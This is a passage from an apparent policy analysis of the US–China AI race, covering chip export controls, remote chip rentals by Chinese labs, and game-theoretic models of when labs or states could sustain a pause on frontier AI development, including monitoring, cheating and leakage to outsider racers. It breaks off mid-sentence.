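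The opposing view is that chips have already decided the question. Lawfare points out that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips Chinese firms can make. A five-gigawatt campus full of Nvidia chips also needs Nvidia's software, spare parts and next generation of chips. Soliman told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, so Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 should slow the deals but not change their direction.

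The two views are partly about different supplies. The UAE has no real alternative supplier of advanced chips, so a threat to buy Chinese ones instead wouldn't be believable today. But it has several alternative suppliers of money, telecoms and ordinary cloud services, and it still uses them.

Yet the UAE's terms have improved sharply since 2024, which suggests it had some bargaining power. This may partly be because it offers things the United States wants outside AI, including military support and a promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years. Nvidia and the American cloud companies also wanted the sales, so the US government was not acting as a single seller trying to get the highest price.

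The UAE seems to have once supplied both the US and China, and to have been well rewarded for largely choosing the US. It has less room to bargain between them than it did in 2023, because each new data centre makes switching harder. Saudi Arabia has given up less and received less. Better Chinese chips would give both Gulf states more leverage. A refusal by Congress to let more American chips go abroad might do the same, because they would have less to lose by turning to China. Hancock reports that lawmakers have used the upheaval at Nvidia to push for several bills on chip controls.

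### Renting chips abroad to Chinese labs

Chinese labs found it simpler to rent American chips over the internet than to arrange hosting deals or smuggle chips in. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this kind of access the path of least resistance. American rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains, they did not clearly cover remote rentals. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips legally and let a lab in Beijing train on them.

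Such deals were common enough to support a business. An operator called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Moonshot, the Beijing lab that develops the Kimi models, was looking for chips in Europe as late as November 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. (Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

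Outsiders can't easily tell who uses which chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. In November Bloomberg reported on documents for a deal in which Moonshot rented 32 servers in China with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so the deal would have involved about 256 chips, which could fit in one room.

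A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close the gap. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster describes how it works:

- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers a data centre that starts to serve such customers after it has received the chips.
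- Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, or a smaller number of newer ones. Data centres that work together as one count together.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
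- Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.

Before this rule, the owner of a large data centre in Malaysia could sell to both American and Chinese labs and let them bid against each other. Now it has to choose between them, because an owner that serves Chinese labs without a licence may not get more chips. A small operator can still rent to both if it stays below the threshold and isn't linked to others.

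The market seems to have reacted within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late October's price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, that sum would rent about 2,200 chips for a year. By 24 November the price had fallen 7 percent, to $7.19, and Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026, and its related coverage). Other things may have lowered the price too, but if the rule was the main cause, it helped American labs both by taking computing power from their rivals and by lowering the price American labs pay for it.

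People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. It still had some access in late November, and a company that wants the rule softened has a reason to stress the damage.

The causes of Z.AI's troubles are hard to separate. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 and is late, partly because American labs have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true, better design can make up for some of the missing chips,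 and the rule will slow Chinese labs by less than the lost computing power suggests.

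## When two leading racers can hold a pause by themselves

A *pause* halts capability development on both sides of a race while safety research continues, whereas export controls slow one side. A pause is easiest to hold when no third racer is close enough to overtake the two leaders and no supplier is willing to help one of them cheat. Even then, each leader has to prefer keeping the pause to breaking it.

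### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the labs increasingly agree a slowdown may be needed, but that none of them can risk going first.

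In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

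In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits instead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

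The United States and China are a long way from agreeing to a pause. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline lets one country warn the other of an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it pursues coordination, so the two countries would be negotiating restraint while the United States restricted China's access to chips.

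Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it. A leader has reason to favor a slowdown that keeps every racer in its current position. Whether two racers could sustain such a slowdown is a separate question, and in one of the main models the leader has to give up its lead.

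### Two labs and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking labs would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each lab picks a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (full speed), knowing what the other has done so far. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger as long as the more capable lab stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both labs' profits. A lab that stops above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

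A lab with capability A, facing a rival with capability A′, earns profit at a rate of

e^(αA − βA′).

Here α measures how much a lab gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the two labs are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever they are above it. They can race, or they can *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Racing makes them faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they have to accept the hazard. Both labs are therefore better off pacing if

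λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose that one lab will race whatever happens. If the other, slightly ahead, slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard for a while. But it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress will hurt it in any case. It slows down only if

λ > (1 − g)α.

The labs race below the first cutoff. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. Between them, either can be an equilibrium, as in an assurance game.

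As an illustration, suppose a year at full speed multiplies a lab's own profit by 2.7 (α = 1) and cuts its rival's by 59 percent (β = 0.9). Safety advances at half of full speed, and the labs discount future profits at 20 percent a year. The cutoffs are then 5 and 50 percent a year. Payoffs are in years of current profit:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
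|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7 | 8.3 | Racing | None |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Either | 8 months |
| 20% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Either | 1.9 years |
| 40% | 6.7 | 2.0 | Either | 6 years |
| 60% | 6.7 | 1.4 | Pacing | Any |

(The last column concerns hidden progress, which the first four leave out.)

At a hazard of 20 percent, racing leaves each lab with half of what it could have had, but neither can avoid this loss by slowing down alone. The further loss from trying may be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a lab with a slight lead gets 0.3448 times its initial rate of profit if it keeps racing. If it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes, it gets 0.3396, or about 1.5 percent less. The hazard in that example is close to the upper cutoff, so the lab is nearly willing to slow down anyway.

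Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 20 percent a year, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium for labs facing a hazard of 30 percent.

When one lab is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then the two move together. The leader agrees to this because the follower will also slow down once it has caught up. If safety is too far behind, waiting takes too long and exposes the leader to too much danger, so it races and keeps its lead. Amodei hopes that labs could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage and without the United States losing its lead. In this model, that isn't guaranteed, at least when only the labs' own interests hold them to the slower pace.

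### Hidden progress

Labs often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. In this version, internal models bring in no profit and create no danger, which may make them look safer than they are.

A lab that breaks the arrangement can now race for the whole lag before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap because both have the same top speed. The prospect of an endless race after discovery deters cheating, but a longer lag lets the cheat enter that race with a larger lead. In the example above, a lag of more than 8 months undoes pacing at a hazard of 10 percent, whereas at 40 percent the labs can tolerate a lag of 6 years.

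Any lag also makes racing harder to leave, because joint racing then remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard. Without a lag, it stops being an equilibrium once the hazard is high enough.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, could shorten the lag. Anthropic has since begun working with some. Evaluators would shorten the lag only if their findings about unreleased models reached the rival lab quickly. A report that convinces the public that a lab is careful, but omits how capable its next model is, would do little to restrain a rival.

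### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work however large the danger. Its "suicide region", in which racers deploy at an expected loss, follows from two short formulas. The first racer to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the racer gains V. Otherwise both racers lose D. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

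deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The advantage of deploying first is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. If π is 80 percent and I is 10, racers deploy as soon as V exceeds 12.5. But deployment brings an expected gain only if V exceeds 62.5 when D is 200, or 512.5 when D is 2,000. The suicide region, where racers deploy despite an expected loss, therefore runs from 12.5 to 62.5 in the first case and from 12.5 to 512.5 in the second.

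The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, not −(1 − π)D, so the loss D still affects the choice between striking and waiting. With the same numbers, and with π now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, a state would strike only for a gain above 62.5. A more destructive war would raise that threshold.

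The result depends on the assumption that if one racer waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader alone determines how far AI is ahead of safety, so a leader that slows down makes both labs safer as long as it keeps the lead. The rival can also see the slowdown and respond to it. Because no single deployment ends the game, both labs always have future profits to protect.

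A variation in the preemption paper itself shows how much depends on this. Suppose a racer believes that its own system is safe with probability π and its rival's with probability π′. The advantage of deploying first becomes

πV − I + (π − π′)D.

The paper uses this formula to explain why a lab that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's may race hardest. If D is 2,000, a lab that believes its system is five percentage points safer than its rival's sees an extra advantage of 100 in going first, and the number would be higher for a larger catastrophe.

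The last term can also count in favour of waiting. Suppose V is 100, so that going first is worth 70 before the last term. If waiting would give the rival time to raise the safety of its system from 80 to 85 percent, the last term would add the same 100 to the case for waiting, and the racer would wait. If D were 200, the term would add only 10, and the racer would deploy.

The preemption model and Fudenberg and Koh's model may apply to different stages of the race. Early on, when neither racer can deploy anything catastrophic, a slower leader leaves more time for safety research. When both have a dangerous system nearly ready and neither can check on the other, the preemption model fits better. The preemption paper makes the same point when it contrasts its model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which racers choose before the race begins and a large enough danger can make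 restraint stable.

### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues study a moratorium on superintelligence between two states, a leader and a follower. Each makes one choice, to pause or to race, and the payoff for winning safely is 1. The model has five symbols:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a given advantage decides the outcome.
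- W is the winner's advantage. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, compared with the value of a safe win.
- s is the safety of a state that races, which they set at 0.85.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. The leader pauses in response to a pause if

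C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^(−B)) · (1 − P) − 1.

It pauses even though the follower is racing if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · (1 − P) − 1.

The follower's conditions are the same with P in place of 1 − P.

Take W = 1, σ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.2. Then B is 0.75 and P is 73 percent, and the conditions become:

| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | At any C | C of at least 0.7 |
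| Follower | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 3.6 |

If C is below 0.7, both race. Between 0.7 and 1.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 1.6, both pause.

The follower is the obstacle to a pause, because it has less chance of winning and more to gain from a sprint. If the winner's advantage W were 0.7 instead of 1, the follower would join a pause once C reached 0.8. Two equal states (Δ = 0) would both race if C were below 0.76 and both pause if it were above about 2.2. Between those values, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

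A cost of 1.6 is a low threshold, since it means that losing control is only 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and most people would rate human extinction far worse than that. The threshold is low partly because the model assumes that a state that pauses takes no risk and can still win. In the example, the leader wins 56 percent of the time even if it pauses and the follower doesn't. Only the winner's safety matters, so a leader that pauses and wins has prevented the catastrophe, which is why C doesn't cancel out here. Under a real moratorium that simply halted development, neither state could count on winning.

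Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government would trade a chance of supremacy for safety. The model also gives each state a single choice, so it leaves out what happens if one of them pauses and then secretly starts again.

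### How much warning a pause leaves

*Agreements Have a Clock* is about secret restarts. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind, using the same illustrative takeoff scenario as the racing model. The two important quantities are *catch-up time*, which is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, and the *response window*, which is how long a country has to act after its rival secretly resumes development.

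A follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch a stopped leader, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Suppose the follower is 100 units behind. Each month, its own research adds 3.4 units of progress, and diffusion from the leader adds 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. At first it covers almost 17 units a month, so at that pace it is six months behind. If the leader stops, the gap is still 31 units after six months and closes only after 12. In Gan's full calibration, where diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, catching up also takes 12 months.

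A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its place. In the simulation, a one-year pause by the leader would cut the probability of catastrophe from 80 percent, when both countries race, to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower it only slightly more, to 27 percent, but two countries can pause for longer. A 24-month pause by both lowers the probability to 7 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent.

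These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its AI programme. If the loser's programme instead continues to completion, a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk, compared with 99 percent for a race.

### The agreement clock

Each country's payoffs in Gan's game, before it pays for monitoring, form a prisoner's dilemma, with the leader's payoff first:

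| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. If a country discovers within the response window that its rival is advancing, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Otherwise, the rival gets 3.2. Compliance yields 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.

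Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and w the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when

m = 0.383/w.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Since m times the length of the window in months must be at least 0.383, the window has to last at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

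At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is well above 6.9 months, the point below which deterrence would take more monitoring than the countries are willing to buy. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up with the paused leader sooner. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance, 6.9 months at month 18.9 and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's AI has improved.

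That date moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Pause holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

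Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself less dangerous. Gan assumes it lowers the risk of catastrophe during compliance from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from keeping the pause to 2.6. The countries are then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. With monitoring at half price, the game no longer applies by month 31.8 because less of the 36-month pause remains than a cheat would need to catch up, so that month is not a point of failure.

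Plan A's pause would last 60 months. On these numbers, it would need either much cheaper monitoring or a way to keep catch-up time constant. Catch-up time would stay at 12 months if neither country added computing power during the pause, but that would require controlling chip supplies as well as research.

A follower also catches up sooner when the two countries are more alike. One with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no pause could begin at the original cost, though one could at half that cost.

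If the two countries are level in capability too, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether a pause holds then depends on how large a lead that country needs before the other can no longer respond. A pause never holds if six months of full-speed progress would be decisive, but it holds until month 12.4 if 12 months' worth is needed. This makes the capability gap between the United States and China, which outsiders can only estimate, one of the most important facts for any treaty between them.

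### Doubts about deterrence and verification

Gan points out that rivals have reached checkable agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A 1989 assessment of nuclear verification separated three tasks that AI inspectors would also face: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time.

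Deterrence in the model is weaker than it sounds, however. The monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would still fail to catch 68 percent of cheats in time. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either would accept. Deterrence still works if governments calculate as the model assumes. But a government that misjudged the odds, or wanted supremacy more than its rival had assumed, might cheat anyway and would probably succeed.

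The threat to restart also has to be believable. A country that catches its rival cheating can resume racing or keep waiting, and in the example racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Those values assume a 40 percent risk of catastrophe when both race. In Gan's own takeoff scenario, that risk is 80 percent, and a country would rather let its rival win than join a race likely to kill everyone. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4.

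A milder scenario doesn't help much. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the threat to race is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. The 18.9-month date therefore depends on a race risky enough that countries want to avoid it, but not so risky that their threat to race stops being believable.

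Gan's inspectors also never raise a false alarm. If they raised one every five years on average, and each one restarted the race, a 36-month pause would have a 45 percent chance of collapsing because of a false alarm. The expected gain to each country would fall from 1.5 to about 0.8. That would pay for 0.030 findings a month, less than the 0.032 that deterrence needed on the first day even without false alarms. Under those assumptions, no pause could start. Requiring a second inspection before anyone restarted would reduce the problem but use up part of the response window.

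Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how to train one, or where to aim a missile. Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources. If adding the security risk raised it by about three quarters, the pause in the example could never begin.

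The model counts a country as beaten once its rival passes its frozen frontier, which may be too pessimistic. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after its scheduled restart, because the follower has nobody left to learn from and its own research is slow. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat, so the threat is serious only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example militarily.

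The end of a pause may be harder to manage than the pause. After 36 months, both countries would have 64 times as much computing power as when they stopped, and the leader would make in 3.6 months the progress that would originally have taken it 18. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts trouble at this stage because reliable monitoring, which calms a race while everyone is far from deployment, also shows a lagging racer when its rival is about to win. The laggard may then deploy an unsafe system first in self-defence.

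The paper's remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. In the earlier example with a loss of 200, the loser would have to get 44 percent for racers to wait until deployment was worth its risk to both of them, and the required share approaches half as the loss grows. The United States and China would have to agree on that share before they restarted, and each would have to believe that a winner with superintelligence would still hand it over.

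## What other racers and suppliers do to a two-party pause

When two racers pause, the others are still free to continue. They may slow down too, or use the time to catch up. Suppliers have to find new customers for whatever the two no longer buy, most likely the racers outside the pause.

### How rivals respond when some labs slow down

In Gan's model of competing labs, one lab's restraint can make its rivals either slower or faster. Every lab keeps a value B if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets the prize Π. For a lab with probability p of winning, a month's lead is worth κΠp(1 − p), where κ measures how much early arrival matters. A catastrophe would cost the lab B + Πp, which is everything it expects to receive. Its reason to hurry depends on the first amount as a proportion of the second:

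κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

If one lab slows down, p rises for each of the others. A further lead may then win them more, but they also have more to lose. The proportion falls, and the rivals slow down, if Πp² is greater than B(1 − 2p). When N labs start level, p is 1/N and the condition becomes

Π/B > N(N − 2).

The prize therefore has to be more than 3 times B for three labs and more than 8 times B for four. For two labs the threshold is 0, so the only rival slows down however large the prize is. The next table gives the proportion, in percent, for a rival in a three-lab race, with κ at Gan's illustrative 7.5 percent a month.

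| Prize | All three labs level | Restrained lab has a 20% chance, rivals 40% each | Restrained lab has no chance, rivals 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 3B | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 9B | 3.75 | 3.52 | 3.07 |

Gan's calibration has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. But if one lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The illustrative risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent. If the rule bound all three labs, the risk would fall to 6 percent.

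A pause by two of the three labs does much better. Gan's equations imply that if two labs held to 0.06 percent, the third would cut its research share to about 4 percent, and the risk would fall to about 17 percent. The third lab would finish almost three years before the others and have an 86 percent chance of the prize, so it would gain little from going faster and would lose nearly everything in a catastrophe.

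However, the two restrained labs would each have only a 7 percent chance of winning the prize, and either could improve its odds by speeding up again. If the third lab expected that, it would slow down less because it would still have rivals to beat. The result therefore depends on the two labs keeping a promise they have good reason to break.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about partial restraint. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The two models agree for a race between two labs. For larger fields, Gan's condition is a reason for doubt, because with four labs and a prize of 3B, a little restraint by one gives the rest slightly more reason to hurry. (In the calibration they couldn't, since four labs already race at full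 speed.)

The timing of the restrained racers' slowdown also matters. In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the limit raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with an equally dangerous system. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader puts 5 percent of its computing power into research and 25 percent into safety throughout, the global probability is 41 percent.

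### Who joins a pause and who stays out

Economists call a group stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark (1983) applied this test to cartels in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*. Firms outside a cartel do better than its members because they get the high price without cutting their output. A small cartel can still survive, since a member that left would lower the price for itself too. Scott Barrett (1994) applied the same test to pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

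An example in the same style shows why stable groups can be small. Suppose six identical racers can each delay, and each month of delay by any racer is worth 1 to every racer because it gives safety research more time. A racer that delays by q months itself loses q²/2. A racer acting alone delays by one month. In a group of k racers, each counts the benefit to all k members and so delays by k months.

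| Racers in the group | Each member delays by | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 1 month | – | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 months | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 months | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 months | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 months | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 6 months | 18 | – |

A member of a group of four gets 10, but would get 11.5 if it left and the other three carried on. A member of a group of three gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves, and a member of a pair would lose 0.5 by leaving. The largest stable group therefore has three members, although all six racers would be far better off if everyone joined. The limit would still be three with sixty racers. Barrett finds more generally that self-enforcing treaties can attract many members when cooperation achieves little, but not when it would achieve a lot.

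The example makes cooperation look easier than it would be in a race, because it leaves out the prize. A pair that delays by two months while four outsiders delay by one loses a month relative to them. If that lowers each member's payoff by more than 0.5, even the pair breaks up. Two racers can therefore hold a pause more easily if the outsiders are too far behind to benefit much from an extra month.

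An agreement that takes effect only when all six racers have signed may fail, because a racer may not believe that the others would give up if it refused. If it did believe this, it would compare 18 with 5.5 and sign. But if the sixth racer refuses, the other five can still get 13.5 each by going ahead without it, compared with 5.5 if they give up, and the sixth can work this out.

Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a moratorium on superintelligence harder to sustain. They solve their model only for two states, but their condition for joining extends easily to any number of equal states. If the winner keeps the whole prize and technological uncertainty is at their middle value, a state joins a pause that all the others keep when the harm from losing control would be at least 0.76 times the benefit of a safe win with two states, 1.35 times with three, and 1.64 times with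 four. The threshold rises because, with more states, each is less likely to win if everyone pauses and so has more to gain from sprinting.

### Chips that the pausing racers don't buy

Outsiders may grow because of the pause even if they don't care about it. *Leakage*, which happens through prices, is the part of a cut that is offset by growth among those who don't restrain themselves.

Suppose the two pausing racers buy one unit less of some input, such as chips. The unsold unit pushes the price down. For every dollar that the price falls, suppliers make a fewer units and outsiders buy b more. If the price falls by d dollars in total, these two changes have to absorb the unsold unit:

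ad + bd = 1, so d = 1/(a + b).

Outsiders buy bd more, which means that the leakage is

b/(a + b).

As an illustration, suppose the two racers buy 600,000 chips a year and outsiders buy 400,000. Outsiders would buy another 50,000 for each $1,000 off the price. If the two racers stop buying altogether, the results are:

| How supply responds to price | Price falls by | Outsiders now buy | Chips made | Leakage |
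|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | $12,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| As much as outsiders' demand (a = b) | $6,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 50% |
| Three times as much (a = 3b) | $3,000 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 25% |

Leakage is probably worst at the start of a pause. A finished data centre stays the same size when rents fall, so its owner will accept any tenant that covers the running costs. Chipmakers can cut production, but they may hesitate to leave expensive factories idle. After a few years they would build fewer factories, and leakage would decline. The supply of experienced researchers is also nearly fixed. If paused labs dismissed their capability researchers, an outsider could hire them, unless they preferred to do safety work or stop working. Leakage is smallest for electricity, since a power station in Texas can't supply a racer on another continent.

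The formula assumes one price for everybody. If a dominant seller sets a separate price for each customer and already had chips to spare, it might have no reason to lower its price to outsiders because two other customers had left. If its factories had been full, though, it would now have chips for outsiders who had been waiting.

A pause on capability research need not reduce the two racers' purchases. Their labs could move their computing power to safety research and serving customers, and keep buying more. The pause would then free up no supplies for outsiders. But both racers' computing power would keep growing, which would shorten the time each has to respond if the other secretly restarts. The two therefore have to choose between a pause that frees up supplies for outsiders and one that makes it easier for them to cheat each other.

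### How fast an equipped outsider catches up

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because it mostly copies the leader. Its own research produces as much progress as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

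Without learning from the leader, catch-up time in months is

12 × log₂[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12))/k].

L is the follower's lag in months and k is its research speed compared with the leader's. (The 12s come from an assumption that research speed doubles every year as computing power grows.) In the calibration, a racer has to quadruple its computing power to double its speed, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power has k = 0.5. With a lag of 6 months and k = 1, the expression in square brackets is 1.29 and the answer is 4.4 months. For other outsiders, the formula gives these catch-up times:

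| Outsider's computing power, compared with the leader's | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 20 months | 27 months | 33 months |
| 25% | 8.0 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 9.3 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 7.0 months | 9.7 months |

The two pausing racers need to restart before an outsider overtakes them, so these times are rough upper limits on the length of their pause. They don't need to catch the outsider cheating, because it never promised to stop. For an outsider two years behind, the limit falls from 33 months to 13 if a supplier raises the outsider's computing power from 1.7 percent of a leader's to half. The pause might then end before safety research has achieved much.

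The first deliveries of chips help an outsider most. For an outsider six months behind, going from 1.7 to 25 percent of the leader's computing power saves 12 months, while going from 25 to 100 percent saves fewer than 4 more. A supplier could therefore undermine a pause with far fewer chips than the leaders own.

If an outsider has few chips and mostly copies the leaders, they can gain more from secrecy than from export controls. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader extends its own pause to match, the illustrative risk of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 percent with slower capacity growth and to 18 percent with slower learning. Secrecy helps much less once a supplier has equipped the outsider, because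 the outsider no longer depends on copying.

### Making suppliers parties to the pause

The leakage formula suggests what a supplier would have to promise. Suppose that when the two racers cut their demand by one unit, suppliers also agree to make z fewer units than they otherwise would at any given price. The leakage is then

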